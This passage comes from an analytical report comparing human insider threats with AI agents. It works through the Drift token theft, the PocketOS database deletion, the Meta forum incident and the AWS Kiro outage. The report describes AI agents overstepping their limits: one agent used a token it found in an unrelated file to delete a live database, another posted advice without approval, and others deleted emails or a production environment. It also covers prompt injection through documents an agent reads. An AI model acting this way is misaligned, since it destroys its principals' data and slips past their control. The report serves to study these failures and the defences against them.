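The sabotage study is harder to interpret because administrators have both skill and access. Most of the saboteurs had technical training, but 61% used only unsophisticated methods, so most of the attacks didn't require much of that training. However, 31% attacked after their employer had disabled their access, which meant they had to get back in. Across the whole study, insiders' methods included using a colleague's password and secretly creating accounts. Some of this takes skill, and some of it relies on access that the company forgot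 to remove. Keeney and colleagues don't report whether the people who had lost their access used more sophisticated methods, which would be the most useful comparison here.

Skill can also be a way to gain position. In one of the banking cases, a trader with some training in computer science wrote much of his employer's software for recording, confirming and auditing trades, and designed it to conceal his own illegal ones. Auditors had to take their concerns to the trader's own supervisor, who told them to stop in case the trader became frustrated and quit. Leeson had control of his records from his old job, whereas this trader gained it through programming. But he could do so only because the bank let a trader write its audit software.

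### Cases that nobody discovered

Both studies cover only incidents that became known, mostly through the press, the courts or the Secret Service. This probably makes insiders look less skilled than they are. Suppose insiders commit 100 simple frauds and 100 skilled ones, and companies discover 60 of the simple frauds and 10 of the skilled ones. Simple frauds would then make up 86% of the 70 known cases but only half of the total. The 87% in the banking study could have arisen in the same way.

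Sabotage usually causes damage that people notice, but an investigator still has to work out that it was deliberate and who did it. An administrator who makes the damage look like a disk failure will not appear in the study. Investigators may also look first at someone who had the password and had recently quarrelled with the boss, which would make access appear more important than it was.

Both studies also leave out people who had the same access and did no harm. If 5% of a bank's employees held technical jobs but 23% of its insider offenders did, a technical employee would be nearly six times as likely to offend as a non-technical one, even though most offenders would be non-technical. The studies establish that ordinary access was often enough for serious harm, but they can't show how much more harm skill makes possible, because the most skilled people are the least likely to appear in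 them.

### An airman with classified files

Jack Teixeira had a technical job, wide access and almost no authority. He was a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who helped maintain an intelligence unit's computer network, and in 2022 and 2023 he shared classified documents with an online chat group. His job didn't require him to read the reports on the network, but his access let him do so. The Air Force inspector general found in 2023 that the unit had also encouraged support staff to attend intelligence briefings so they would understand the purpose of their work. This made it less clear that people should see only what their job requires. Colleagues had noticed him taking notes on classified material and looking at intelligence unrelated to his job. The inspector general concluded that if they had reported everything they knew, the leaks could have ended months earlier.

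Teixeira leaked documents by typing them out and photographing printed copies. He altered no files, gave no orders and approved nothing, so he would have scored as nearly harmless on a measure of reach that counts only what someone can change. Read access can likewise make an AI agent dangerous, even without permission to change anything, if the agent can send what it reads to outsiders.

### Where AI agents differ from insiders

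The comparison with AI agents holds best for how jobs are assigned. A deployment agent that changes the production database and also writes the only log its supervisors read is in much the same position as Leeson, and its mistakes would be as hard to see as his bets. Randazzo and colleagues note that most intrusion detection tools are not designed to catch someone who uses simple commands from their own account, and an agent that deletes the wrong records with its own credential would probably look just as normal. Managers may also be as reluctant to restrict an agent that seems to be doing excellent work as Barings was to restrict its star trader.

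Barings had only one Leeson, but a company can run the same agent in hundreds of places at once. A message or an unusual file that leads one copy into a mistake may lead the others into it too. Copies also make poor checks on each other. If two clerks each miss 10% of false entries, and their misses are unrelated, only 1% will get past both. Two copies of one model that overlook exactly the same entries will let 10% through. Real copies would fall in between, depending on how different their instructions and information are. Railton was a useful check on Leeson because he had no part in Leeson's work and no reason to accept his explanations.

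Agents also work faster than people. Leeson took six months to lose his first £2 million, and even his final collapse took weeks. An agent with the right permissions can delete a database in seconds, so a monthly or even daily check may come too late to prevent the damage. However, a company can record everything an agent reads and does, and can shut it off immediately. The Independent reported that Leeson shredded documents and dodged meetings. An agent can do the equivalent only if its permissions let it alter its own logs or keep itself running, which is a good reason to withhold those permissions.

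The threat of punishment should not restrain an agent as it does a person, because an agent has no career or liberty to lose. Although 65% of the insiders in the banking study and 85% of the saboteurs had not considered the consequences of what they did, these figures don't show that the threat rarely deters people. Both studies leave out employees who thought about prison and left the money alone, and there may be a great many of them. Agents also lack the most common human motives in these cases, since they have no debts to pay and no bonus to protect. Harm from an agent is more likely to begin with an error, a badly chosen instruction or an outsider.

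Outsiders can influence human insiders as well. In several of the banking cases they paid employees to alter records, and one man got login details from a credit card company's help desk by posing as a distraught shop worker. But he had to find someone and deceive them in conversation, whereas an agent may follow an instruction hidden in an invoice, a web page or a support ticket, because it receives its instructions and the material it reads as the same kind of text. Anyone who can write something the agent will read may therefore be able to use its permissions, even without an account at the company.

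The insider studies may also understate how much capability matters for agents, because people's skills tend to match their jobs. Bank clerks could alter credit reports but mostly could not have written a logic bomb, and the staff who could have written one also controlled the servers. An agent's skills come from its model, whatever job the company gives it. A refund agent built on a leading model may have a clerk's permissions and an administrator's knowledge of computers.

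## Stored credentials in the Drift breach and the PocketOS deletion

In August 2025, attackers copied customer records from a large number of companies, using credentials that belonged to Drift, an AI agent that chats with visitors on company websites. In April 2026, a coding agent at a startup called PocketOS found a credential in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the company's live database. Each credential worked for anyone who presented it and gave access to something its owner would never have given a stranger. Drift's AI had no part in the theft, whereas the PocketOS agent chose the deletion and carried it out. Comparing the two cases helps show when an agent's capability affects the harm that such a credential can do.

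### How an access token works

The credentials in both cases were tokens. A token is a long string of characters that one program sends to another to prove that it has permission. Suppose a company wants Drift to save the names of promising visitors in Salesforce, where the company keeps its customer records. An administrator starts the connection from Drift's settings, logs in to Salesforce and approves it. Salesforce then issues a token to Drift, which sends it with every later request. Under this arrangement, known as OAuth, Drift never receives the administrator's password, and the company can cancel the token without changing anyone's login.

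The drawback is that Salesforce gives the records to anyone who presents an ordinary token, and no person has to type a password or confirm a code on a phone. These tokens usually expire, so the service also issues a refresh token, which a program can exchange for a new one. The Drift attackers took both kinds, according to The Hacker News (2025).

Drift held so many tokens because its agent had to work at any hour, on every customer's website, without anyone logging in. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Salesloft, which owns Drift, advertised more than 5,000 customers across its products. Customers had also connected Drift to other services, and the attackers stole tokens for Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI as well as Salesforce.

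Drift would have appeared on any one customer's permission graph as an outside program with a few links. It was a hub on the combined graph of all customers, which none of them could see. A customer could check what Drift was able to do in its own Salesforce account, but had little way of knowing how attractive a target Drift had become by also holding the other customers' tokens.

### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

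Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company posts security notices, reports the findings of Mandiant, the firm it hired to investigate. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. They then got into the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran and took the customers' tokens.

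Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got from the code to the cloud when CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* appeared. Mandiant's later summary says the attackers searched for secrets and copied some that Salesloft kept in its software settings. One of those secrets may well have given them access to the next system, in which case they were using stored credentials before they reached the customers' tokens.

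The attackers used the tokens between 8 and 18 August. According to Google's report on the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), they counted the records of each type in the customers' accounts, such as accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, and then exported large volumes of them. They then searched the exported text for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August. A week later Google found that the attackers had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, all of them connected to Drift by their owners.

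The usual figure for the size of the breach is more than 700 organisations, but sources differ on what it counts. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, later wrote that the breach "impacted" more than 700, and CyberScoop described the same number as targets, including one that kept the attackers out. By then, nearly 40 companies had publicly said they were caught up in it. The 700 figure is better read as the number of organisations exposed. The number that lost data is probably in the hundreds, since Cloudflare, one of the victims, wrote of hundreds.

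According to FINRA, the tokens let the attackers impersonate the Drift application, so they could send requests straight to Salesforce without having to trick the chat agent. Their tools carried the identifiers of ordinary Python programs. The agent's intelligence played no part in this, and a chatbot with a fixed menu of three questions would have exposed the same records if it had held the same tokens.

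The security company Zscaler is the clearest example. It had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons, so Drift's agent was doing no work for it at the time of the attack. Zscaler planned to retire its Drift token by the end of August, but the token was still active, and the attackers used its permissions to take customers' names, contact details and licence information, along with the text of some support cases.

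Capability may have mattered earlier, when companies decided what to connect. A business has more reason to give customer records to an agent that can use them in a conversation than to one that only collects email addresses. If so, better models increase the number of valuable access tokens that suppliers hold, even though the models do no harm with them.

### Why the token failed at Okta and worked at Cloudflare

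Okta, a company that sells login systems, also used Drift, and the attackers had a token for its Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attackers' attempts to use the token failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved internet addresses.

This limit was available to other customers too. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) notes that Drift had published the IP addresses its traffic came from, and that Salesforce lets customers restrict access by IP address. But David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that setting up the restriction can take days or weeks of testing and requires help from each supplier. Many suppliers don't offer the setting.

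Cloudflare (2025), which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, published an account of what happened without such a barrier. The attackers first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August. Over the next two days they studied how the company's support system worked and how many requests it allowed. They returned on 16 August to count the support cases, and the next day they copied their text in just over three minutes. They then deleted the record of the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs. It learned of the breach on 23 August, six days after the theft and three days after Salesloft cancelled the tokens.

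Cloudflare apparently didn't limit which IP addresses could use Drift's token, though it doesn't say so explicitly. The attackers logged in from two addresses on Salesloft's list of malicious ones, so restricting the token to Drift's published addresses would have blocked them. Cloudflare's advice to other companies after the breach included address restrictions.

This comparison comes about as close as real incidents do to holding everything but position fixed. The two customers faced the same attackers and used the same supplier and agent, but they differed in what the token could do from an unfamiliar address. Expertise doesn't explain the difference, because Cloudflare and Zscaler both sell security products, and more than 20 security companies disclosed that the attack had affected them.

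The comparison still covers very few companies, and Okta, which sells a product for restricting tokens, is describing its own success. The outcome also depended on how hard the attackers tried. Bradbury said they were not persistent, and thought that a single script had tried all the tokens in turn. Okta's limit was enough to stop a script. But the attackers had been inside Drift's cloud environment, and a more determined group, or an AI agent that tried to get around the refusal, might have managed to send requests from one of Drift's approved addresses.

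Okta also recommends tying a token to the program that received it. In one such method, called DPoP, the program signs each request with a secret key, and the receiving service checks that the signature matches the token. A thief who copies only the token can't use it. But a thief who is already inside the supplier's systems may be able to copy the key too, in which case DPoP doesn't help.

### What the stolen records opened next

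Drift's tokens let the attackers read customer records, and some of those records contained further credentials because people who ask for technical help often paste in whatever might be relevant, including logs and keys. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its customers' tokens for Cloudflare services. It replaced all of them and saw no sign of misuse.

The attackers were looking for such tokens and testing them. On 9 August, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, they tried a token that Cloudflare had issued to one of its customers, but it was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where they got it, but suggests it may have come from another Drift customer.

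If a customer has pasted a deletion key into a support case, anyone who can read the case can delete whatever the key allows. Few companies could say which of their old support cases contain such a key, so even the people who give an agent read access to them often don't know everything it could do.

It is less certain whether the stolen secrets led to a later breach. In late October 2025 attackers began using tokens from another supplier, Gainsight, which has similar links to its customers' Salesforce accounts. SecurityWeek confirms that Gainsight was one of the Drift victims. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* repeats a claim by the hacking group ShinyHunters that it got into Gainsight with secrets from the Drift theft. The claim is plausible, but the group profits from being feared. An analyst at Google had told Krebs on Security in 2025 that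 there was no compelling evidence linking the group to the Drift theft.

Millward (2026) reported in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* that Klue, a supplier of market intelligence, found an intruder in June 2026 in the systems that connect it to its customers. As in the Drift breach, the intruder read customers' Salesforce data, and some of those customers were security companies.

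### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, had a coding agent working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers can try things without affecting customers. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, which Crane calls Anthropic's flagship model.

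Crane describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent came across a mismatch between credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for the token it needed and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single command, which deleted the volume and the live customer database on it in nine seconds.

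Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services. He says he did not know it could also delete the live database, and that he would never have stored it if he had known.

Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, and it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. This fits the facts, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it has any record of its earlier reasoning. Neither Crane nor Railway explains how an agent working in staging came to send the identifier of a live volume.

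The agent also listed the rules it had broken, which many news reports emphasised. The main rule it quoted from its instructions prohibits destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a rented disk is not a git command, so the rule didn't literally cover what happened, though a sensible reader would have understood its purpose. Crane concludes that written instructions to the model can't be the only safeguard, and that the hosting company's systems have to enforce the limit. The case supports him, since Railway's system checked only the token.

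### What the token allowed

Railway replied a few days later in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which agrees with Crane on the main facts. The agent found one of the customer's own Railway tokens on the user's machine, and Railway treated its request like any other. But Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, while Abdelwahab says that Railway offered tokens with different levels of access. Crane's token was the broadest type, which gave access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

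Both men are partly right. The sizes Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, while Crane mainly objects to what it can do there. If, as Crane says, a token can carry out any operation within its area, the smaller sizes would have had the following effects.

| Size of token | Area it opens | Could it delete the live database? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user has on Railway | Yes, as happened |
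| Workspace | One team's workspace | Yes, if the database is in that workspace |
| Project | One project | Yes, if the database is in that project |
| Project, staging only | The test copy | No |
| Project, production only | The live system | Yes |

Crane needed the token to manage web addresses, which would normally belong to the live system. A careful founder who chose the most limited token for that job might therefore have picked the one in the last row and still lost the database. To do the job without allowing the deletion, Crane would have needed a token that could only edit web addresses. Railway offered specific permissions of this general kind, but through a separate login system for outside apps.

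The agent's route also mattered. If Crane had deleted the volume by hand on Railway's website, he would have had 48 hours to change his mind, but a command sent directly by a program took effect at once. Abdelwahab complains that the agent "skipped past" Railway's protections, but this is a poor defence, because they covered only the routes that Railway expected people to use. Railway now recommends that agents connect through a newer service with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and says this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That is true at most for an agent that stays within the service, since one that can search a developer's files may still find an old token and use it elsewhere.

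A person could make much the same mistake. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer had two volumes in conflict and tried to fix the problem by deleting one, but it was the wrong one and held the company's live data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The command was the same one Cursor's agent later used, and the post mentions no AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Abdelwahab writes that people know the difference between a live system and a test copy, and that agents often don't. That may be true in general, but this customer knew the difference and still deleted the wrong volume.

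### The backups and the recovery

PocketOS's backups seemed to have been deleted along with the database. Railway's documentation page *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Crane discovered this after the deletion, and the most recent copy he could find elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental businesses that used PocketOS had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

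But Railway also kept copies at another site in case of fires or hardware failures, whether or not a customer had arranged backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable, and that Railway recovered the database with all of its data. Mallett (2026) writes in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the recovery came two days after the deletion. Crane wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion. It was accurate about what he could reach at the time, but many people who read only that post will believe the data was lost for good.

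The copies survived because Crane's token gave no access to them. Whichever model it used, the agent could directly reach the database and the backups that PocketOS controlled, but not the systems that only Railway's staff could use. PocketOS was also lucky in the type of damage. In a later thread on Railway's help forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased the contents of a database asked for the same rescue. Railway's staff replied that the two cases were very different, because PocketOS's agent had deleted the whole volume, and Railway keeps a snapshot for such deletions. An agent that had emptied the database but left the volume in place might have done more lasting damage.

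Later retellings changed several of these details. Mallett writes that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Anthropic supplied only the model, and a separate company, Anysphere, developed Cursor. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says that the agent found a key to Amazon's cloud, deleted the database, then looked for the backups and deleted those too. Crane and Abdelwahab both describe a Railway token and a single command. Smith's version makes the agent seem determined to prevent recovery, but the agent sent no separate command to destroy the backups. Readers who relied on Smith's account would give too much weight to the agent's tendencies and too little to where Railway kept the backups.

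### Changing the model or the credential

Using a weaker or stronger model at Drift would not have affected the theft, but restricting the token would have. Okta was protected by a limit on the IP addresses from which its token could be used. A token that could add new sales leads but not read old support cases would have left the attackers with little to steal, though it would also have made the agent less useful for answering existing customers.

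The model mattered more at PocketOS. The agent had to interpret an error, search files, recognise a token, work out which service accepted it and write a valid command. A model that failed at any of these steps would have left the database alone. The harm therefore required some capability, but not a rare level of it. The command was short, Railway documented it publicly, and by 2026 much cheaper models could probably have written it too.

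A stronger model could have made the outcome better or worse. It might have checked which environment the volume belonged to, as a good engineer would have, or realised that the token was not meant for this job and asked Crane first. But a model that is better at getting past obstacles is also better at finding credentials. The outcome depends largely on whether the model treats a missing permission as a reason to stop, which is a tendency as much as a capability.

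Crane raises the same question from the customer's side. He expects AI companies to say he should have used a better model, and points out that he was already using the best one on sale. His case shows that a leading model is not safe enough to be the only protection. It can't show whether a leading model is safer than a weaker one, because nobody knows how many other agents met the same kind of obstacle that week and stopped. Suppose a leading model causes a disaster once in 100,000 sessions and a weaker one does so once in 10,000. If developers run 10 million sessions on the leading model and 500,000 on the weaker one, the leading model will cause 100 disasters and the weaker one 50. Counting news stories would make the leading model look twice as dangerous, although it is ten times safer per session. Any count of damage by AI agents has this problem unless it also includes the sessions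 without damage.

The effect of a narrower credential is easier to predict. If Crane's token could only have edited web addresses, Railway would have refused the command regardless of the agent's reasoning or model. But the agent had already searched one unrelated file for a token, and it might then have searched others. PocketOS would have needed to narrow or remove every powerful credential on the machine, because the agent could have used any that it missed.

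Railway's remedy doesn't depend on finding every token. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), within a week of the deletion the company made volumes deleted by a program recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted on its website already were. The same agent with the same token could still delete the volume and interrupt the service, but Crane could reverse the deletion without waiting two days for Railway's staff. A 48-hour recovery period would not have helped Drift's customers, because nobody can take back data that a thief has already copied.

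## Advice from an agent on Meta's internal forum

In March 2026, an agent at Meta helped to expose sensitive data just by giving a wrong answer to a question. An employee who had the permissions to expose the data followed its advice. The PocketOS agent, by contrast, needed a token to delete the database.

### What the agent did

Jyoti Mann of The Information first reported the story from internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. It should have shown the answer only to the engineer, according to The Verge, as quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026).

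The employee who had asked the question followed the advice, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026). For almost two hours, engineers could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level. It told The Guardian that "no user data was mishandled", and a source told The Information that there was no evidence anyone had exploited the access. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* adds that Meta's internal report mentions other, unspecified contributing issues, so the bad advice may not have been enough on its own to cause the breach.

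The action that the agent took without approval was its forum post, though some later accounts suggest that it opened up the data itself. VentureBeat describes an agent that "operated with privileged access", and *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database, blames the exposure on an agent acting without authorisation. The confusion probably comes from The Information's opening sentence, in which the agent takes "action without approval" that leads to the exposure. Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". Meta has an interest in blaming an employee rather than its own software, but The Information's account, which rests on internal documents, describes the same sequence. VentureBeat concedes that nobody had yet publicly explained the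 exposure in forensic detail.

### From a forum post to user data

The harm resulted from four steps, and the agent took only the first. The last column lists safeguards that could in principle have interrupted each step.

| Step | Whose permission it needed | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent posts its answer | The agent's permission to post | Making the engineer confirm each post |
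| The employee decides to follow it | Nobody's | A test, or a second opinion |
| The employee makes the change | The employee's | A second person's approval |
| Other engineers can see the data | The access they have just gained | An automatic check for unusual access |

Someone reviewing the agent's permissions would have seen that it could post on a forum, and would probably have considered that harmless. The dangerous permission was the employee's, and it wouldn't have looked odd to a reviewer either if changing such settings was part of the job. A reviewer could see how the agent might affect the settings only by combining the permission graph with the communication network. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, made the same point in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, saying that the agent didn't need privileged access because it only needed a person to trust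 its output.

This is reach through others, and the forum made it much wider. Suppose the forum's readers can between them change 300 systems, while the engineer who prompted the agent can change 5. An agent that can post to the forum has an outer limit of 301 resources, counting the forum itself. If the same agent, with the same model and knowledge, can only reply privately to the engineer, its outer limit is 5.

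VentureBeat calls the incident a case of the "confused deputy", the security term for a trusted program tricked into misusing its authority. The term fits the employee better than the agent, though nobody tried to trick anyone.

### Meta's defence

The Verge reported that a human could have posted the same advice. This is true, and it supports the view that position matters, because anyone who could post on that forum and had the same wrong idea could have caused the same exposure.

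It is less convincing as a defence of the agent. A person might have tested the advice before posting it, as The Verge's report points out. An agent can also answer many more questions. If a colleague answers 5 questions a week and gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 answers, they will post a dangerous answer about once every four years. An equally reliable agent that answers 500 questions a week will post one about every two weeks.

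Meta's spokesperson also said that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had "known better, or did other checks". But people post questions on forums because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to spot a wrong one.

The spokesperson added that a disclaimer in the footer identified the answer as a bot's, and that the employee's own reply in the thread showed they knew this. Such disclaimers don't seem to do much. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people notice and check false answers from AI systems, including the kind that employers provide to staff. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures reviewed. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no effect on how medical students used its diagnostic advice.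 Links to sources, which make an answer easier to check, worked better, as did descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail. Explanations without sources made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how easily a language model can talk people out of a correct answer. In the third of their four experiments, 420 students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then got advice on five of the questions from GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that is no longer available. For each student, the model argued either for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. The fifth was the question the student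 had answered correctly with the most confidence, and on it the model always argued for the wrong answer.

Some students talked with the model, while others saw only a one-line hint giving its answer. Half the groups learned the correct answer after each question. The figures below are the share of students who gave up their correct answer on the fifth question.

| | Model right on the first four | Model wrong on the first four |
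|---|---|---|
| Conversation, students told the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, students not told | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, students told the correct answers | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, students not told | 19% | 16% |

Overall, 42% switched after a conversation and 17% after a hint, although their average confidence beforehand was 95%. Someone that confident would switch by chance about 2.5% of the time, according to the formula Jones and colleagues used in their first experiment. A forum post that gives reasons is somewhere between a hint and a conversation.

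The employee at Meta was presumably much less sure than these students. Jones and colleagues' second experiment is closer to that situation, because students had little confidence on the last question, 23% on average. The students did not learn the correct answers. The model persuaded about 89% of them, whether it had been right or wrong on the earlier questions, and it did no better when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. Chance would explain a good part of this, since people who are nearly guessing switch easily, but not most of it.

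These rates may be lower in a workplace. The researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as it could and allowed it to lie, whereas Meta's agent was presumably trying to help. The students also had little to lose. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments with an AI adviser that was usually wrong. People relied on the adviser less and overrode it more often when they earned money for accuracy. An engineer with a job to protect may be more careful still. However, Jones and colleagues warned the students in their first experiment that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically, and it still persuaded 79% of them on the last question.

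In the fourth experiment, people followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, which is another reason to doubt that a colleague's bad advice would have been just as dangerous. But the human advisers were other participants in the study, and an experienced engineer might well be more persuasive than a student arguing about physics.

### Whether a better model would have helped

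A more capable model might have known the right answer, but nobody outside Meta can check because the news reports identify neither the model nor the advice. It is also unclear whether a more capable model would have kept its answer private. That seems to depend on the model's tendencies, but capability can matter too. A month earlier, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had used OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the in-house tool resembled. She told it to check with her before doing anything to her inbox, but it began deleting her emails anyway. According to VentureBeat, she said the agent lost her instruction when it ran short of space and condensed its earlier messages. A model with a better memory might have kept the instruction.

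A better model may also earn more trust, so that people check less and its remaining errors do more harm. Results from Jones and colleagues give a rough idea of the possible effect. Suppose a weak model gives dangerous advice in 20 of every 100 answers and a strong one in 5. If people treat the weak model like the one with the bad record, they will follow 21% of its dangerous advice, or about 4.2 answers in every 100. If they treat the strong model like the one with the good record, they will follow 67%, or about 3.4. Cutting errors by three quarters would then reduce harm by only a fifth. At these rates of trust, a model that gave dangerous advice a third as often as the weak one would do slightly more harm.

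The calculation exaggerates, because its rates of trust come from models that were always right or always wrong. It also assumes that people find out when advice was bad. When the students got no feedback, a good record made no detectable difference to trust, so a model with a quarter of the errors would do about a quarter of the harm. Meta found its mistake within two hours, but many bad settings go unnoticed for much longer, and people who rely on the agent that suggested them would have no reason to trust it less.

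Making advice more convincing without making it more accurate can lead people to accept more of it when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was wrong a quarter of the time. With one version of the interface, people accepted 68% of the correct advice and overrode 44% of the wrong advice. With another, they were more willing to agree with the AI but no better at telling when it was right, accepting 77% of the correct advice and overriding only 35% of the wrong advice.

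### Agents presented as employees

Trust may also depend on where a company places an agent on its organisation chart. Matthew Kropp and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) wrote about an experiment on this in Harvard Business Review in May 2026. BCG's summary of the article, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), reports that in a study of more than 1,200 managers, participants found 18% fewer errors when the experimenters presented an AI as an employee.

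The working paper behind the article, *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), gives a more limited result. The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources and analysed the work of 813 who completed the experiment and passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five budget documents or job descriptions containing deliberate errors. One group was told that an AI tool had drafted them, a second that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that it was Alex, a human employee. All three groups received the same documents, so the author's apparent capability did not vary.

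On average, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. It mattered only among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, about 23% of those surveyed. In that group, managers caught about 37% of the errors when they thought the author was an AI tool and about 30% when they thought it was an AI employee. With the employee label, a combined score that also penalises false alarms was 16% lower, and managers assigned 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass quotes a manager whose company has an agent named Kevin. When there is an error, people there usually ask why Kevin made a mistake.

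If the same 23% held among the 813, the result comes from fewer than 200 managers, or about 60 for each label. Companies that put agents on the chart also differ from those that don't, though Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they compared managers by company size, industry or their own use of AI. The instructions also described the AI tool as a recent addition and ALEX-3 as a member of the team for six months, so some managers may have relaxed because of the six months rather than the job title. But Alex the human had also been there for six months, and managers did not check his work significantly less well than the tool's.

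The same managers were more likely to ask for another reviewer when asking could cost them money, 72% compared with 50%. Wiles told HCAMag, in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, that they were "kicking it down the road". That criticism may be unfair, because the payment rewarded managers for asking when they had missed more than half of the errors, and most of them had. Managers' decisions about whether to ask matched their performance about 17 percentage points more often with the AI employee.

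The extra reviews could make up for some of the lost attention. Suppose that each second reviewer is as good as the first and that their misses are unrelated. With the tool, half of the documents get a second review, and the company catches about 49% of the errors. With the AI employee, 72% get one, and the company catches about 45%. The gap shrinks from 7 points to 4, but the company pays for nearly 50% more second reviews and still misses more errors than it did with the tool.

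## The Amazon outage and what human approval catches

In December 2025, a coding agent called Kiro reportedly deleted and rebuilt part of a live system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The engineers who let it do this didn't need anyone else's approval, and AWS later made review by a colleague mandatory. How much this review helps depends on how many harmful actions reviewers stop. Several studies from 2026 offer evidence on this.

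### The newspaper's account and Amazon's reply

The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, make certain changes in mid-December, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer running them and gave them the same permissions. Such changes would normally have needed a second person's approval, but these engineers could proceed without it.

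Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. The interruption was limited to one of the company's 39 geographic regions and one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending. Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, saying any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

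The two accounts disagree less than they appear to. A spokesperson confirmed the outage to Reuters, and Amazon did not deny in its published reply that Kiro deleted the environment. The accounts do conflict over a second incident, which reportedly involved another Amazon coding tool. Amazon called it "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS, but also said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, which suggests there was a second incident of some kind.

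Amazon's defence is, in effect, that position caused the outage. Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have stopped a person, a script or an agent equally well. But a script deletes an environment only if somebody has written that command into it, whereas the newspaper's sources say Kiro itself chose the deletion. Deleting and rebuilding is a reasonable way to repair a test system, so Kiro may have made the same kind of mistake as the PocketOS agent, which guessed that its deletion would affect only a test copy. Neither Amazon's account nor the newspaper's identifies the model or describes the engineers' request, so outsiders can't tell whether a more capable model would have chosen differently.

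Amazon also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user changes that setting. The engineers therefore either approved the deletion or had changed the setting. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent fix the problem "without intervention", which suggests they had changed the setting. If so, AWS had no approval step for the deletion, rather than one that failed.

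### The review rule that AWS added

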